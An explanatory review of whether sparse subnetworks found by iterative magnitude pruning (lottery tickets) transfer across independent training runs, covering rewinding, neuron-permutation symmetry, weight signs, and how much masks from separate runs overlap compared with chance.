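# Whether sparse subnetworks found by pruning can be reused across independent training runs

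## Pruning masks, winning tickets and independent training runs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each weight belongs to a connection between simple units, called neurons, which are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by the weights on its incoming connections, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Training starts from random weights (the initialisation) and adjusts them in thousands of small steps, each based on a handful of examples, to reduce the network's errors. The standard procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, mainly the initial weights and the order of the examples. Two runs with different seeds end with different weights even when everything else is the same.

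Pruning removes weights from a trained network by setting them to zero. A mask records the result, with a one for each weight kept and a zero for each weight removed. Sparsity is the share of weights removed and density is the share kept, so a network at 90% sparsity has 10% density. The simplest method is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) took it as known that pruning can remove more than 90% of the weights of some networks without harming their accuracy.

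A pruning mask comes from one training run, and it may not be useful in another run that has different initial weights, data or task. Whether it transfers does not by itself show whether it reflects something about the task or only an accident of its original run, mostly because the order of neurons is arbitrary and can differ between runs.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

The masks in this literature mostly come from a procedure called iterative magnitude pruning, which alternates training with small cuts:

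1. Give the network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Among the weights that remain, find the 20% with the smallest magnitude and set their mask entries to zero.
4. Return every surviving weight to its saved value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, holding the removed weights at zero, until the mask is as sparse as desired.
6. Train the masked network once more from the saved weights and compare its accuracy with that of the full network.

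Each round prunes a fifth of the remaining weights, so the density after *n* rounds is 0.8ⁿ, which is 80% after one round, 51.2% after three, 10.7% after ten and about 6.9% after twelve. A network of 266,000 weights, the size of the smallest one Frankle and Carbin used, would have about 18,000 left after twelve rounds. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) gives the general formula, a sparsity of 1 − (1 − p)ⁱ after *i* rounds that each prune a fraction *p* of the remaining weights, and still describes 20% as the typical cut. Twelve rounds and the final test require thirteen complete training runs, and Frankle and Carbin used only small image datasets because of this computational demand.

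Pruning to the same density in one cut takes only one training run, but the resulting networks do worse at high sparsity. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, explained why in geometric terms. A network's weights define a point in a space with one axis per weight, and a mask confines that point to a flat slice where the removed weights are zero. A trained network is surrounded by a region of other good solutions. After a modest cut, the slice still passes through this region and retraining brings the network back into it, but after a large cut the slice misses the region. Retraining also changes the weights' magnitudes, producing new small weights that the next cut can remove without harm.

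Paul and colleagues' evidence comes from ResNet image classifiers, in which successive pruned solutions matched the full network's accuracy when a straight line of low error connected them and fell short when none did. If they are right, a mask picks out a slice through one region of good solutions. Another run may settle in a different region, which the same slice may not pass through.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

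Frankle and Carbin added step 4, the return to the saved values. Engineers had previously found pruned networks hard to train from scratch, and they continued training the surviving weights from their trained values. Frankle and Carbin instead reset those weights to their values from before training and found that the small network then learned as well as the large one.

They hypothesized from this that a dense (unpruned) network with random initial weights contains a subnetwork that, when trained by itself from those same initial values, reaches at least the full network's test accuracy in no more steps. The paper was posted in 2018 and published at a conference in 2019, so the literature dates it both ways. Let θ₀ be the initial weights, *m* a mask, and m ⊙ θ₀ the initial weights with the masked ones set to zero. Suppose the full network, starting from θ₀, reaches its lowest validation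 loss at step *j* with test accuracy *a*, and the network starting from m ⊙ θ₀, trained on the same data with *m* fixed, does so at step *j′* with accuracy *a′*. The hypothesis is that there is a mask *m* that keeps only a small fraction of the weights and for which j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a.

Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its connections had lucky initial values. A ticket consists of both the mask and those initial weights. The hypothesis does not cover the mask alone, and when they kept the mask but drew new random weights, the advantage largely disappeared.

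The clearest results came from LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With 21% of the weights left, the winning ticket reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. Test accuracy rose by about 0.3 percentage points as pruning continued, and fell back to the full network's level only when 3.6% of the weights were left.

They also offered a bolder conjecture, which they said they had not tested: that SGD finds and trains a well-initialised subset of the weights, and that large networks train easily because they contain so many candidate subsets. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, notes that people often use the hypothesis's name for this conjecture. The hypothesis and the conjecture need separate evidence, because a subnetwork can be trainable by itself without being the part responsible for the whole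 network's successful training.

### Why larger networks needed rewinding

Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets in two larger classifiers of colour photographs, VGG-19 and a small ResNet, at the usual learning rate (the size of each training step). To find them, they had to lower the rate or raise it gradually from zero.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, changed the recipe instead. They let the full network train for a short while, between 0.1% and 7% of the whole run, and saved the weights at that point. After each cut the survivors went back to these early values. This is rewinding, and it replaced the return to step zero for most networks of any size. The same team's fuller account, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, covers four standard image classifiers,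 two on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset and two on the much larger ImageNet collection:

| Network and data | Accuracy lost with a return to step zero | Point from which rewinding works |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3.2 points | 0.8% of training |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 2.8 points | 1.6% of training |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.4 points | 5.5% of training |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 2.4 points | 3.5% of training |

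With a return to step zero, these pruned networks did no better than networks with randomly chosen masks.

Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of each pruned network from identical weights, varying only the random order and distortion of the images. When training started from step zero, the copies of the larger networks ended in separate regions of low error. When it started from roughly the points in the table, a few per cent into training, both copies ended in the same region. The pruned networks also reached full accuracy from about the same points. This match in timing across a few image classifiers does not prove a cause, but it holds both where pruned networks fell short of full accuracy and where they reached it, including LeNet, whose copies ended in the same region even from step zero.

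*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (December 2025) reports that iterative pruning still fails on deeper models without rewinding, though it also proposes a less compute-intensive search for tickets near the start of training.

Rewound weights are no longer random, because they have already had some training on the data. Frankle and colleagues therefore stopped using the term "winning ticket" for subnetworks with rewound weights, and used "matching" for subnetworks that equal the unpruned network's test accuracy. Paul and colleagues kept "winning ticket" for both random and rewound weights, which is common usage. A fair test of a rewound mask in a new run also requires briefly training the new dense network before applying the mask.

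### The same function in different positions

A mask refers to weights by their position: the third incoming weight of the fortieth neuron in layer two, say. The numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, however. A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ),

where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of neuron *j*, bⱼ is a constant, σ is the nonlinear function and aⱼ is the outgoing weight. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Anyone can therefore renumber the neurons, moving each one's incoming and outgoing weights along with it, and f stays the same. Robert Hecht-Nielsen described this symmetry in 1990, and Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey it along with its many relatives.

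An example with two neurons shows how swapping neurons changes a mask. Here σ is ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The networks have no constants, and pruning removes the two smallest of their six weights. The second network below is the first with its neurons swapped.

| Connection | First network | Its mask | Second network | Its mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
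| input 1 to neuron 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| input 2 to neuron 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −4 | 1 |
| input 1 to neuron 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| input 2 to neuron 2 | −4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| neuron 1 to output | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| neuron 2 to output | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With both inputs equal to 1, each network outputs 6.2, and each outputs 6 after pruning with its own mask. Applying the first network's mask to the second reduces the output to 0.4, because the mask removes the two large incoming weights and keeps the two small ones. This happens even though the networks compute the same function and their masks differ only in how the units are numbered.

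Retraining could repair the damage in this toy case. A mask keeps the same connections in a new run of the same architecture, so the network can still represent exactly the same functions. When a transplanted mask fails, it is because training from the new starting weights does not reach a good solution among those functions. Applying the mask also stops the neurons from being interchangeable. In the table, the first mask connects neuron 1 to input 1 and neuron 2 to input 2. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) states, citing earlier work, that the neurons in a layer can no longer be reordered if a fixed mask leaves each one with a different, non-empty set of incoming connections.

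*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of possible orderings for ResNet-50 at about 10 to the power 55,109, and notes that only the seed determines which of these equivalent versions a run reaches. The scale of a neuron's weights is also arbitrary. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that, with a nonlinear function like the one above, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the output unchanged. This rescaling can still change the mask. If we divide the incoming weights of neuron 1 in the first network by 20 and multiply its outgoing weight by 20, its two incoming weights become the smallest in the network, and magnitude pruning would cut the neuron off entirely.

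### Which runs, and what counts as reuse

People who ask whether masks carry over between runs often mean different pairs of runs. The most similar pair has the same initial weights and differs only in the order of the data. Neuron 40 starts out identical in both runs, so a position in the mask initially refers to the same thing in each. Even so, the experiments with paired copies show that larger networks with the same initial weights can move into separate regions of weight space during training.

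Other pairs share a pretrained model, a network already trained on a large general dataset, which each run then fine-tunes, or trains further, for its own purpose. Their common starting point is therefore far along in training. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports that image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights end close together in the same low-error region, while models trained from random weights do not. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models fine-tuned from one pretrained model can instead settle into a small set of regions. Pruning experiments of this kind usually rewind to the pretrained weights. In *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026), for instance, the saved weights are the pretrained network plus a new, random output layer.

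Runs are fully independent only when they start from different random weights. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled such runs for five sizes of language model, with ten seeds per size. The seed determines both the initial weights and the data order. In such runs, neuron 40 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 40 in another. Any of these pairs of runs can also differ in dataset or task.

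"Reuse" also has several meanings. In the strictest sense, an experimenter copies the mask's zeros and ones to the same positions in the new network, which gives an unpermuted mask. In a looser sense, the experimenter first uses a matching algorithm to find which neurons of the two networks correspond, then reorders the mask to produce a permuted mask. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*. They hypothesized that an unpermuted mask fails with new initial weights because it is aligned with the wrong region of solutions. In the loosest sense, no mask is transferred, and the claim is only that both networks contain some small part that does the same job, whatever its weights.

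That last claim also needs qualifying, because equally good networks do not behave identically. On two multiple-choice science tests, van der Wal and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Whether a subnetwork can be reused depends on how the two runs are related and what counts as reuse. Successful transfer between two fine-tuned copies of one model is little evidence that a mask will transfer between runs started from new random weights, where neurons in the same position may have different roles. If an unpermuted mask fails to transfer between independent runs, both may still have learned the same computation, as the two-neuron network shows.

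The question interests people who want to inspect AI systems. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* argues that tests of inputs and outputs alone seem unlikely to catch dangerous patterns of cognition, so inspectors need to look inside the model. An auditor who has traced an unwanted behaviour to certain weights in one model needs to know whether that finding holds for the next model or whether to start the search again.

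## Keeping the mask and redrawing the weights

The most direct test of whether a mask works in another run is to keep the mask, draw new random initial weights and train again with the same data, task and architecture. Sparse masks usually perform worse with new initial weights than with their original ones, but the size of the gap varies a great deal between networks and depends partly on the design of the comparison.

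### The original control

As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask of every network they pruned and redrew the initial weights. For LeNet, they took masks from five runs and gave each one three new sets of weights, drawn from the same distribution as the originals. The pruned networks with their original initial weights, called winning tickets, matched the full network's accuracy until about 2.9% of the weights remained, while the networks with new weights began to lose accuracy at 21.1%. With 21.1% of the weights remaining, the winning tickets were half a percentage point more accurate and reached their lowest validation loss 2.51 times faster. Both versions could still learn the training images perfectly with at least 5% of the weights, so the new weights mainly hurt accuracy on unseen images.

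Results were more mixed for their small convolutional networks, which slide small filters of weights across a photograph. The tickets stayed more accurate than the full network down to 2% density, and the redrawn networks (same mask, new weights) trained more slowly and lost accuracy much sooner as more weights were pruned. At moderate sparsity, though, the redrawn versions of the two shallower networks kept their accuracy or gained some. Frankle and Carbin took this as a sign that the mask's structure might help by itself.

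Zhuang Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that pruned networks train well from new random weights, which seemed to contradict the lottery ticket result. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this for VGG-19 at up to 80% sparsity, the limit of Liu's data. Beyond that point, networks with redrawn weights did much worse, while tickets trained with a gradually rising learning rate matched the full network at up to 98.5% sparsity. Frankle and Carbin's explanation was that a very large network has more weights than it needs, so the starting values hardly matter at 80% sparsity.

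Some masks fail on new weights because the weights are drawn at the wrong scale. Standard initialisation sets the spread of a neuron's weights by its number of inputs, which keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer. If a mask removes 95% of the inputs but the weights are drawn as if all of them remained, the signal shrinks at every layer. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, corrected this by setting each weight's variance to 2 divided by the number of inputs the mask leaves its neuron. In a 95% sparse LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, the correction raised average accuracy from 63.0% to 97.7%. In an 80% sparse VGG-16 on ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 51.8% to 62.5%, still well below the full network's 69.3%.

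The correction made no difference to ResNet-50, which stayed at 70.6%, compared with 76.8% for the full network. ResNets contain normalisation layers, which already compensate for a bad scale by rescaling the signals between layers. Scale also does not seem to explain the original LeNet result. The weights that survive pruning there tend to have started out larger than average, at least in the upper layers, so Frankle and Carbin also tried drawing new weights from the tickets' own starting values, but this helped very little.

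### Layer densities and particular connections

A mask determines how many weights each layer keeps and which ones. Shuffling the mask within each layer separates these two factors, because it preserves each layer's density but randomizes which connections remain.

The test became well known through methods that prune before training. SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow score the weights of an untrained network and remove those with the lowest scores. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* reports that Frankle and colleagues found these methods fail "sanity checks" such as shuffling the mask within each layer or redrawing the weights. A method fails if the change does not hurt performance. These methods had apparently found little more than good densities for the layers.

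A SNIP mask fails the checks but can be reused with new weights without loss, as can any random mask with the same layer densities. A mask that passes contains more information, but that information is tied to one set of weights, which makes the mask harder to reuse. The search method in *Concrete Ticket Search* chooses the whole mask at once, and its masks pass. In ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, shuffling the masks within layers lowered accuracy, especially at high sparsity. Redrawing the weights also lowered accuracy in a version of the method that prunes before any training. At 1.44% density in ResNet-20, the main version reached 80.3% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for SynFlow, 67.7% for SNIP and 62.6% for GraSP.

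Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller set of these controls in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. In a Bayesian neural network, each weight is a probability distribution, here defined by a mean and a standard deviation, and the network averages its predictions over several random draws of the weights. The researchers pruned Bayesian and ordinary versions of three image classifiers on CIFAR-10 over 20 rounds, until about 1.2% of the weights were left. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 are convolutional networks, and ViT-tiny is a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how to relate them.

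At each sparsity they made one change to the ticket and retrained it. One change was to keep the mask and redraw the weights. The others kept the original initial weights and shuffled the mask in one of three ways:

- Layer-wise shuffling keeps the density of each layer.
- Even shuffling gives every layer the same density.
- Global shuffling scatters the kept positions over the whole network, so that a small layer can lose all its weights.

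In the convolutional networks, even and global shuffling removed the ticket's whole advantage. The reason may be that layers differ greatly in size. The first layer of VGG-19 has 1,728 weights and the last convolutional layer has 2.35 million, so a uniform density of 1.2% would leave the first layer with about 21 weights. Pruning by magnitude across the whole network removes more from the deeper layers, which are usually larger. Layer-wise shuffling keeps this pattern, and it came close to the ticket's accuracy. Redrawing the weights also came close, and did slightly better than layer-wise shuffling. Kuhn and colleagues concluded that most of the masks' benefit comes from the layer densities, and a little more from the particular connections.

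ViT-tiny behaved differently and did well only with the original mask and the original weights. Every change, including redrawing the weights, lowered its accuracy by about the same large amount. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that convolutional filters are already suited to images, while a transformer has to learn to process images from data and so depends more on its initial weights. They did not test this explanation. Training a vision transformer from scratch on CIFAR-10 is also unusual, since engineers normally pretrain one on a much larger dataset.

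The convolutional result may also make masks look more reusable than they are. Kuhn and colleagues reset the surviving weights to their values at step zero, and Frankle and colleagues had found that pruned ResNets reset this way did no better than networks with random masks. A subnetwork that already performs poorly has little accuracy to lose when its weights change. Consistent with this, the ResNet-18 in the Bayesian study did better at every sparsity when training continued from the trained weights instead. The error bars also cover repeated predictions from the same trained network, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

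### Learned masks against random masks

If layer densities matter most, a random mask with sensible densities should do about as well as a learned one on new weights. Frankle and Carbin had already reported something like this in an appendix. Tickets with redrawn weights beat random masks in LeNet, but the two did equally well in all their convolutional networks.

They attributed the exception to the position of the handwritten digits in the middle of the image, which makes connections from the edge pixels of little use. A mask can record this, and the information should carry over to another run because input pixels keep the same positions whatever the seed, whereas hidden neurons have no fixed order. A convolutional filter passes over every part of the image, so its mask cannot single out the useful pixels.

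*Sign-In to the Lottery* (Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea at a larger scale, with a 90% sparse ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The masks came from three methods that find a mask during training. AC/DC alternates between dense and sparse training, RigL keeps replacing small weights with new connections, and STR learns a threshold below which weights become zero. The table gives the percentage test accuracy of each method, followed by that of networks retrained with its mask from different starting weights.

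| Starting weights | AC/DC | RigL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, no restart | 74.68 | 73.75 | 73.65 |
| New random weights | 70.60 | 71.89 | 68.38 |
| Trained magnitudes, random signs | 70.94 | 72.40 | 68.35 |
| Random magnitudes, trained signs | 74.88 | 73.74 | 73.77 |

A random mask that gave every layer the same number of weights reached 71.56%. With new random weights, two of the three learned masks did worse than this, and the third did only 0.3 points better. The learned masks came from full training runs on more than a million images, but redrawing the weights removed almost all of their benefit.

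Gadhikar and colleagues also cite Su and colleagues (2020) and Ma and colleagues (2021), among others, for the finding that random masks can match masks chosen before training. Complete tickets, which include their early weights, may still be better than random masks.

The comparison also depends on the learning rate. In Frankle and Carbin's pruned VGG-19, the original weights beat new ones at a rate of 0.01 but not at the usual 0.1, and the full network also performed worse at the low rate. In the small ResNet, the best tickets reached 89.5% accuracy at the low rate, while the full network reached 90.5% at the high rate. An experimenter who uses only the low rate will therefore find a clear advantage for tickets, which may disappear if the full network is tuned first. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the lack of an agreed experimental setting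 as an open problem, and this lack probably explains much of the dispute.

### The signs of the kept weights

Each kept weight has a sign and a magnitude, and redrawing it changes both. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) tested the effects of sign and magnitude separately in LeNet and the three small convolutional networks. They replaced the tickets' initial weights with new random values, with the same values shuffled within each layer, or with a single constant per layer, made positive or negative. All three replacements did worse than the original weights. All three improved when the researchers gave each new value the sign of the weight it replaced, and even the constants then did as well as the original weights.

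Frankle and Carbin found earlier evidence for this by adding random noise to the initial weights of LeNet tickets. Noise with half the spread of the weights had little effect, and even with three times the spread, the tickets outperformed networks with redrawn weights. If the weights follow a normal distribution, noise that large still leaves about 60% of the signs unchanged, compared with 50% for a complete redraw.

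In larger networks, keeping the initial signs is not enough. Gadhikar and colleagues found that about half of the signs in their ResNet-50 changed between the start and end of training, as many as chance would produce. The mask with trained signs and random magnitudes recovered the full accuracy of all three methods (bottom row of the table), while trained magnitudes with random signs were hardly better than a complete redraw. Most of the useful signs were in place early. Signs from epoch 10 (after ten passes through the data) came within about two points of the original accuracy for STR and within one point for the other two methods, and signs from epoch 30 matched it.

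A network with one neuron shows why training might not find the right signs. Its output is a·σ(wx), where σ is ReLU, and suppose the correct solution has both *a* and *w* positive. If the two start with equal magnitude, gradient descent with very small steps keeps their magnitudes equal. To change sign, *w* has to pass through zero, but *a* is also zero at that point, so the gradient vanishes and training stops. Training therefore succeeds only if both signs are right at the start, which happens in one random draw out of four. With extra inputs, the neuron's other weights keep *a* away from zero while *w* changes sign. A dense network can therefore correct a wrong sign in *w* that the pruned network cannot, although it still cannot correct *a* if *a* starts out negative.

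Gadhikar and colleagues designed a method, Sign-In, to make these changes easier without a dense run. It replaces each weight with the product of two trainable numbers and needs nothing from an earlier run. In the one-neuron case, this lets training succeed when *a* starts negative, but they proved that no continuous rewriting of the weights can do the same when *w* starts negative. On ImageNet, Sign-In raised the accuracy of the 90% sparse random mask from 71.56% to 72.19%, which closes only a small part of the gap.

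### Carrying signs to new weights

In *Find A Winning Sign*, Baik and Lee (2025) tried to make a mask and its weight signs work with any random initialisation. They started with learning rate rewinding, a variant of iterative pruning that keeps the trained weights after each pruning step and restarts only the learning-rate schedule. They then combined the resulting subnetwork's mask and signs with new random magnitudes and retrained it.

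On CIFAR-100, Oh and colleagues found that keeping the signs of the weights as well as the mask gave little improvement over keeping the mask alone. But when they also copied the normalisation layers' parameters from the first run, the new network came close to the source network's accuracy. A normalisation layer's learned scales start at one and nearly always stay positive, so their signs contain almost no information, and resetting their magnitudes discards what the layer has learned. Oh and colleagues offer this as the reason Frankle, Schwab and Morcos found in 2020 that signs without magnitudes were not enough.

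They then changed how the first run trains, using a method called AWS. Every pass through the network uses a random mixture of the current normalisation parameters and their initial values. The subnetwork learns to work with either, so the new run can start with untrained normalisation parameters. The table gives their ImageNet accuracies in per cent.

| Network and density | Full network | Learning rate rewinding | Its signs on new weights | AWS | Its signs on new weights |
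|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 14% | 75.26 | 74.58 | 71.94 | 73.63 | 73.65 |
| MobileNetV2, 21% | 69.42 | 67.76 | 64.03 | 66.17 | 66.02 |
| MLP-Mixer, 11% | 59.57 | 58.61 | 56.91 | 58.77 | 58.62 |

Networks with the AWS signs lose almost no accuracy when given new weights. In ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, however, the special training that produces those signs lowers accuracy in the first run by 1 to 1.6 points compared with ordinary learning rate rewinding. VGG-11 on CIFAR-100 was an exception to the general pattern, because signs from ordinary learning rate rewinding worked on new weights without special training.

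These results differ from those of Gadhikar and colleagues, who recovered full accuracy in ResNet-50 using signs from ordinary pruning methods. Oh and colleagues lost 2.6 points in the same architecture using signs from learning rate rewinding. The two groups used different pruning methods and training recipes, and nobody has shown which difference is responsible. Both groups agree that the mask needs trained signs.

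A mask with signs constrains the new network much more than a mask alone. It specifies whether each initial weight is positive, negative or zero, which gives every neuron roughly the role that the neuron in the same position had in the old network. The two runs are independent only in the magnitudes of their initial weights. Oh and colleagues found that the new networks ended up in the same low-error region as the source, with little or no rise in error on the straight line between them. So the transfer works by steering the new run back to the first run's solution, and it offers little evidence that the mask would suit a solution the new run reached independently.

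### Tickets relearn an old solution

Ordinary winning tickets also return to the first run's solution. Evci and colleagues started from a pruned solution, which is a network trained and pruned in the usual way, with its final weights. They rewound it to make a ticket, retrained the ticket five times, and measured the straight-line distance between the resulting weights and those of the original solution. They did the same with the mask on new random weights.

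| Measure | LeNet-5 ticket | LeNet-5, new weights | ResNet-50 ticket | ResNet-50, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from pruned solution before training | 13.6 | 17.5 | 147.1 | 200.4 |
| Distance after training | 8.0 | 25.6 | 39.4 | 216.0 |
| Predictions that differ from the pruned solution's | 0.9% | 2.8% | 9.4% | 20.3% |
| Test accuracy | 98.5% | 97.2% | 75.7% | 71.2% |

The tickets started closer to the pruned solution and moved towards it during training, while the networks with redrawn weights moved away. The loss had no barrier along a straight line from a trained ticket to the pruned solution, but it did along a line from a redrawn network. The tickets made such similar predictions that averaging five of them raised ImageNet accuracy by only 0.5 points, compared with 2.9 points for five redrawn networks. The tickets' advantage came from where they started. Evci and colleagues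 also measured the size of the gradients and found the tickets no better than other sparse networks.

A pruning mask should fail on newly drawn weights, because the mask alone does not lead training to the old solution. The early weights also have to put the network within reach of it. With new weights, training starts elsewhere and has to find a different solution using connections that suited the first one. A permuted mask might suit the new solution better.

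The zeros in a mask also depend on the first run. Zhou and colleagues froze pruned weights at their initial values instead of at zero, and accuracy dropped except at high sparsity. They reasoned that most pruned weights had been moving towards zero during training, so setting them to zero does some of the training in advance. When they zeroed only the pruned weights that had shrunk and froze the other pruned weights at their initial values, the networks did as well as ordinary tickets at low sparsity and better at high sparsity.

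Applying an ordinary magnitude mask to the original random weights, without training them, gave nearly 40% accuracy on handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10%. A mask that kept only large weights whose sign had not changed during training reached 80%. Replacing each kept weight with a constant of the same sign raised this to 86%. A new random draw puts different values in the removed positions, and there is no particular reason for those values to move towards zero during training, so the mask should lose this advantage.

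The ResNet-50 comparison is somewhat unfair, because Evci and colleagues rewound that ticket to about the sixth epoch and gave the redrawn networks no early training. This may explain some of the 4.6-point gap. The LeNet-5 tickets restarted from step zero and still beat the redrawn networks by 1.3 points, so early training cannot be the whole explanation.

Evci and colleagues also trained and pruned ResNet-50 from five different random starts, finding a new mask in each run. These networks averaged 75.7% accuracy, the same as the tickets, and their predictions differed on 16% of the test images. Different random weights can therefore lead to equally good sparse networks, but in these experiments each set of weights needed its own mask.

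## How much independently found masks overlap

Even if each set of starting weights needs its own mask, masks from different runs could keep many of the same weights. Researchers measure this overlap by counting the weights that two masks both keep. Masks from fully independent runs overlap about as much as random ones. This is weaker evidence against reuse than it seems, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary.

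### The overlap to expect by chance

Any two masks share some weights by chance. Suppose each mask keeps a fraction *p* of a network's *N* weights, chosen independently at random. A given weight is in both masks with probability p², so the masks share about p²N weights. Each mask contains pN weights, so the shared fraction of each mask is about p²N / pN = p. The Jaccard overlap instead divides the number of shared weights by the number in at least one mask, about 2pN − p²N, which gives p²/(2p − p²) = p/(2 − p).

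At 20% density, two random masks share 20% of their weights, and their Jaccard overlap is 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11. At 1% density, they share 1%, and their Jaccard overlap is 0.01/1.99, or about 0.005. The Jaccard formula is approximate because it divides one average by another, but *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) derives an equivalent formula and reports excellent agreement with generated masks. The same arithmetic applies to any two sets of weights, such as the weights that reinforcement learning changes in two language models.

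An overlap figure is hard to interpret without the network's density. *Intrinsically Sparse Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2019) reports that ten runs of a sparse text-processing network ended with about 8% of their connections in common in one type of layer and 4.5% in another. The paper cites these low figures as support for the idea that many different sparse structures work equally well. But an 8% overlap is what chance would produce at 8% density, and far more than it would produce at 1%.

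Counting removed positions as agreement is misleading, since two random masks at 99% sparsity agree on 98% of all positions. In *Signing the Supermask* (2022), masks that keep, remove or flip the sign of each weight agreed on about half of all positions across 50 runs. Chance could produce that much agreement. If each run removed a random 99% of a layer's weights, about 60% of the layer's positions would be zero in all 50 masks.

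The baseline also depends on how the kept weights are spread over the layers. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) pruned a small convolutional network that classifies internet traffic by attack type. A single magnitude threshold for the whole network kept 71% of the weights in the first layer, 11% in the second and 71% in the last, or 20% overall. If the kept weights were random within each layer, two such masks would share 44% of their weights, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.28. If they were random across the whole network, the figures would be 20% and 0.11. Layer densities alone can therefore produce a large overlap, even when no particular connection matters.

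### Runs with different starting weights

Biswas also recently measured mask overlap across fully independent runs. Five networks were trained from different random weights with the data in different orders, and their masks shared "only about 12%" of the surviving weights. At 80% sparsity in every layer, two random masks would share about 20% of their surviving weights, which is a Jaccard overlap of about 11%. The 12% is probably a Jaccard figure, since an overlap far below chance would be hard to explain. If so, the masks overlap about as much as random ones.

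Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, found the same in image classifiers. They drew five sets of initial weights and ran iterative pruning five times on each, letting other random choices vary, such as which examples went into each batch. They used a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their baseline was the hypergeometric distribution, which describes the number of matches between two random masks of fixed size. The overlap between masks from different initial weights closely matched this distribution.

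Their text gives overlaps as a percentage of the mask's size, but some of the printed baselines look like Jaccard values:

| Network and data | Sparsity in the caption | Chance share | Chance Jaccard | Printed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | 50% | 50% | 33% | about 50% |
| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | 80% | 20% | 11% | about 10% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 10% | 5.3% | about 5% |
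| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 10% | 5.3% | about 2.5% |

The first baseline can only be a share, the next two fit Jaccard similarity, and the last fits neither. Most likely, all four are shares, and the last three plots show masks pruned one step further than their captions state. Those masks would then have sparsities of 90%, 95% and 98%, with chance shares of 10%, 5% and 2%. The main text supports this for the two CIFAR-10 networks, giving their sparsities as 95% and 98%. The comparison with chance holds either way, provided that the observed overlaps and the baseline use the same measure.

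### Runs with identical starting weights

Grosse and Backes reported chance-level overlap even between runs with the same initial weights. On Fashion-MNIST, where chance was about 10%, overlaps clustered around 10% in the third and fourth layers and were mostly below 20% in the first, with a few at 26%. The share of weights that overlap by chance varies more in small layers. Its standard deviation is about (1 − p)/√N, where p is the layer's density and N is its number of weights. At 20% density, that is 6.5 percentage points for a layer of 150 weights and less than half a point for one of 30,000. At 50% sparsity, about 7% of a typical mask's weights were in all five masks from the same initial weights, compared with 6.25% expected by chance.

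Fixing part of the randomness in training raised the overlaps well above chance. On Fashion-MNIST, most were between 25% and 60%, and some in the first layer exceeded 70%. Even masks from networks trained on different datasets overlapped more than expected by chance in some layers. In the fourth layer, for example, the overlap was 7.5% to 15%, compared with about 5% by chance.

The chance-level overlap reported for identical starting weights is doubtful. Small networks with the same initial weights often end in the same low-error region, as LeNet did in the paired runs of Frankle and colleagues, and pruning should then keep many of the same weights in each. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) confirms, over 30 runs from fixed initial weights, that changing only the data order changes the mask, but a changed mask can still overlap with the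 original more than chance would predict.

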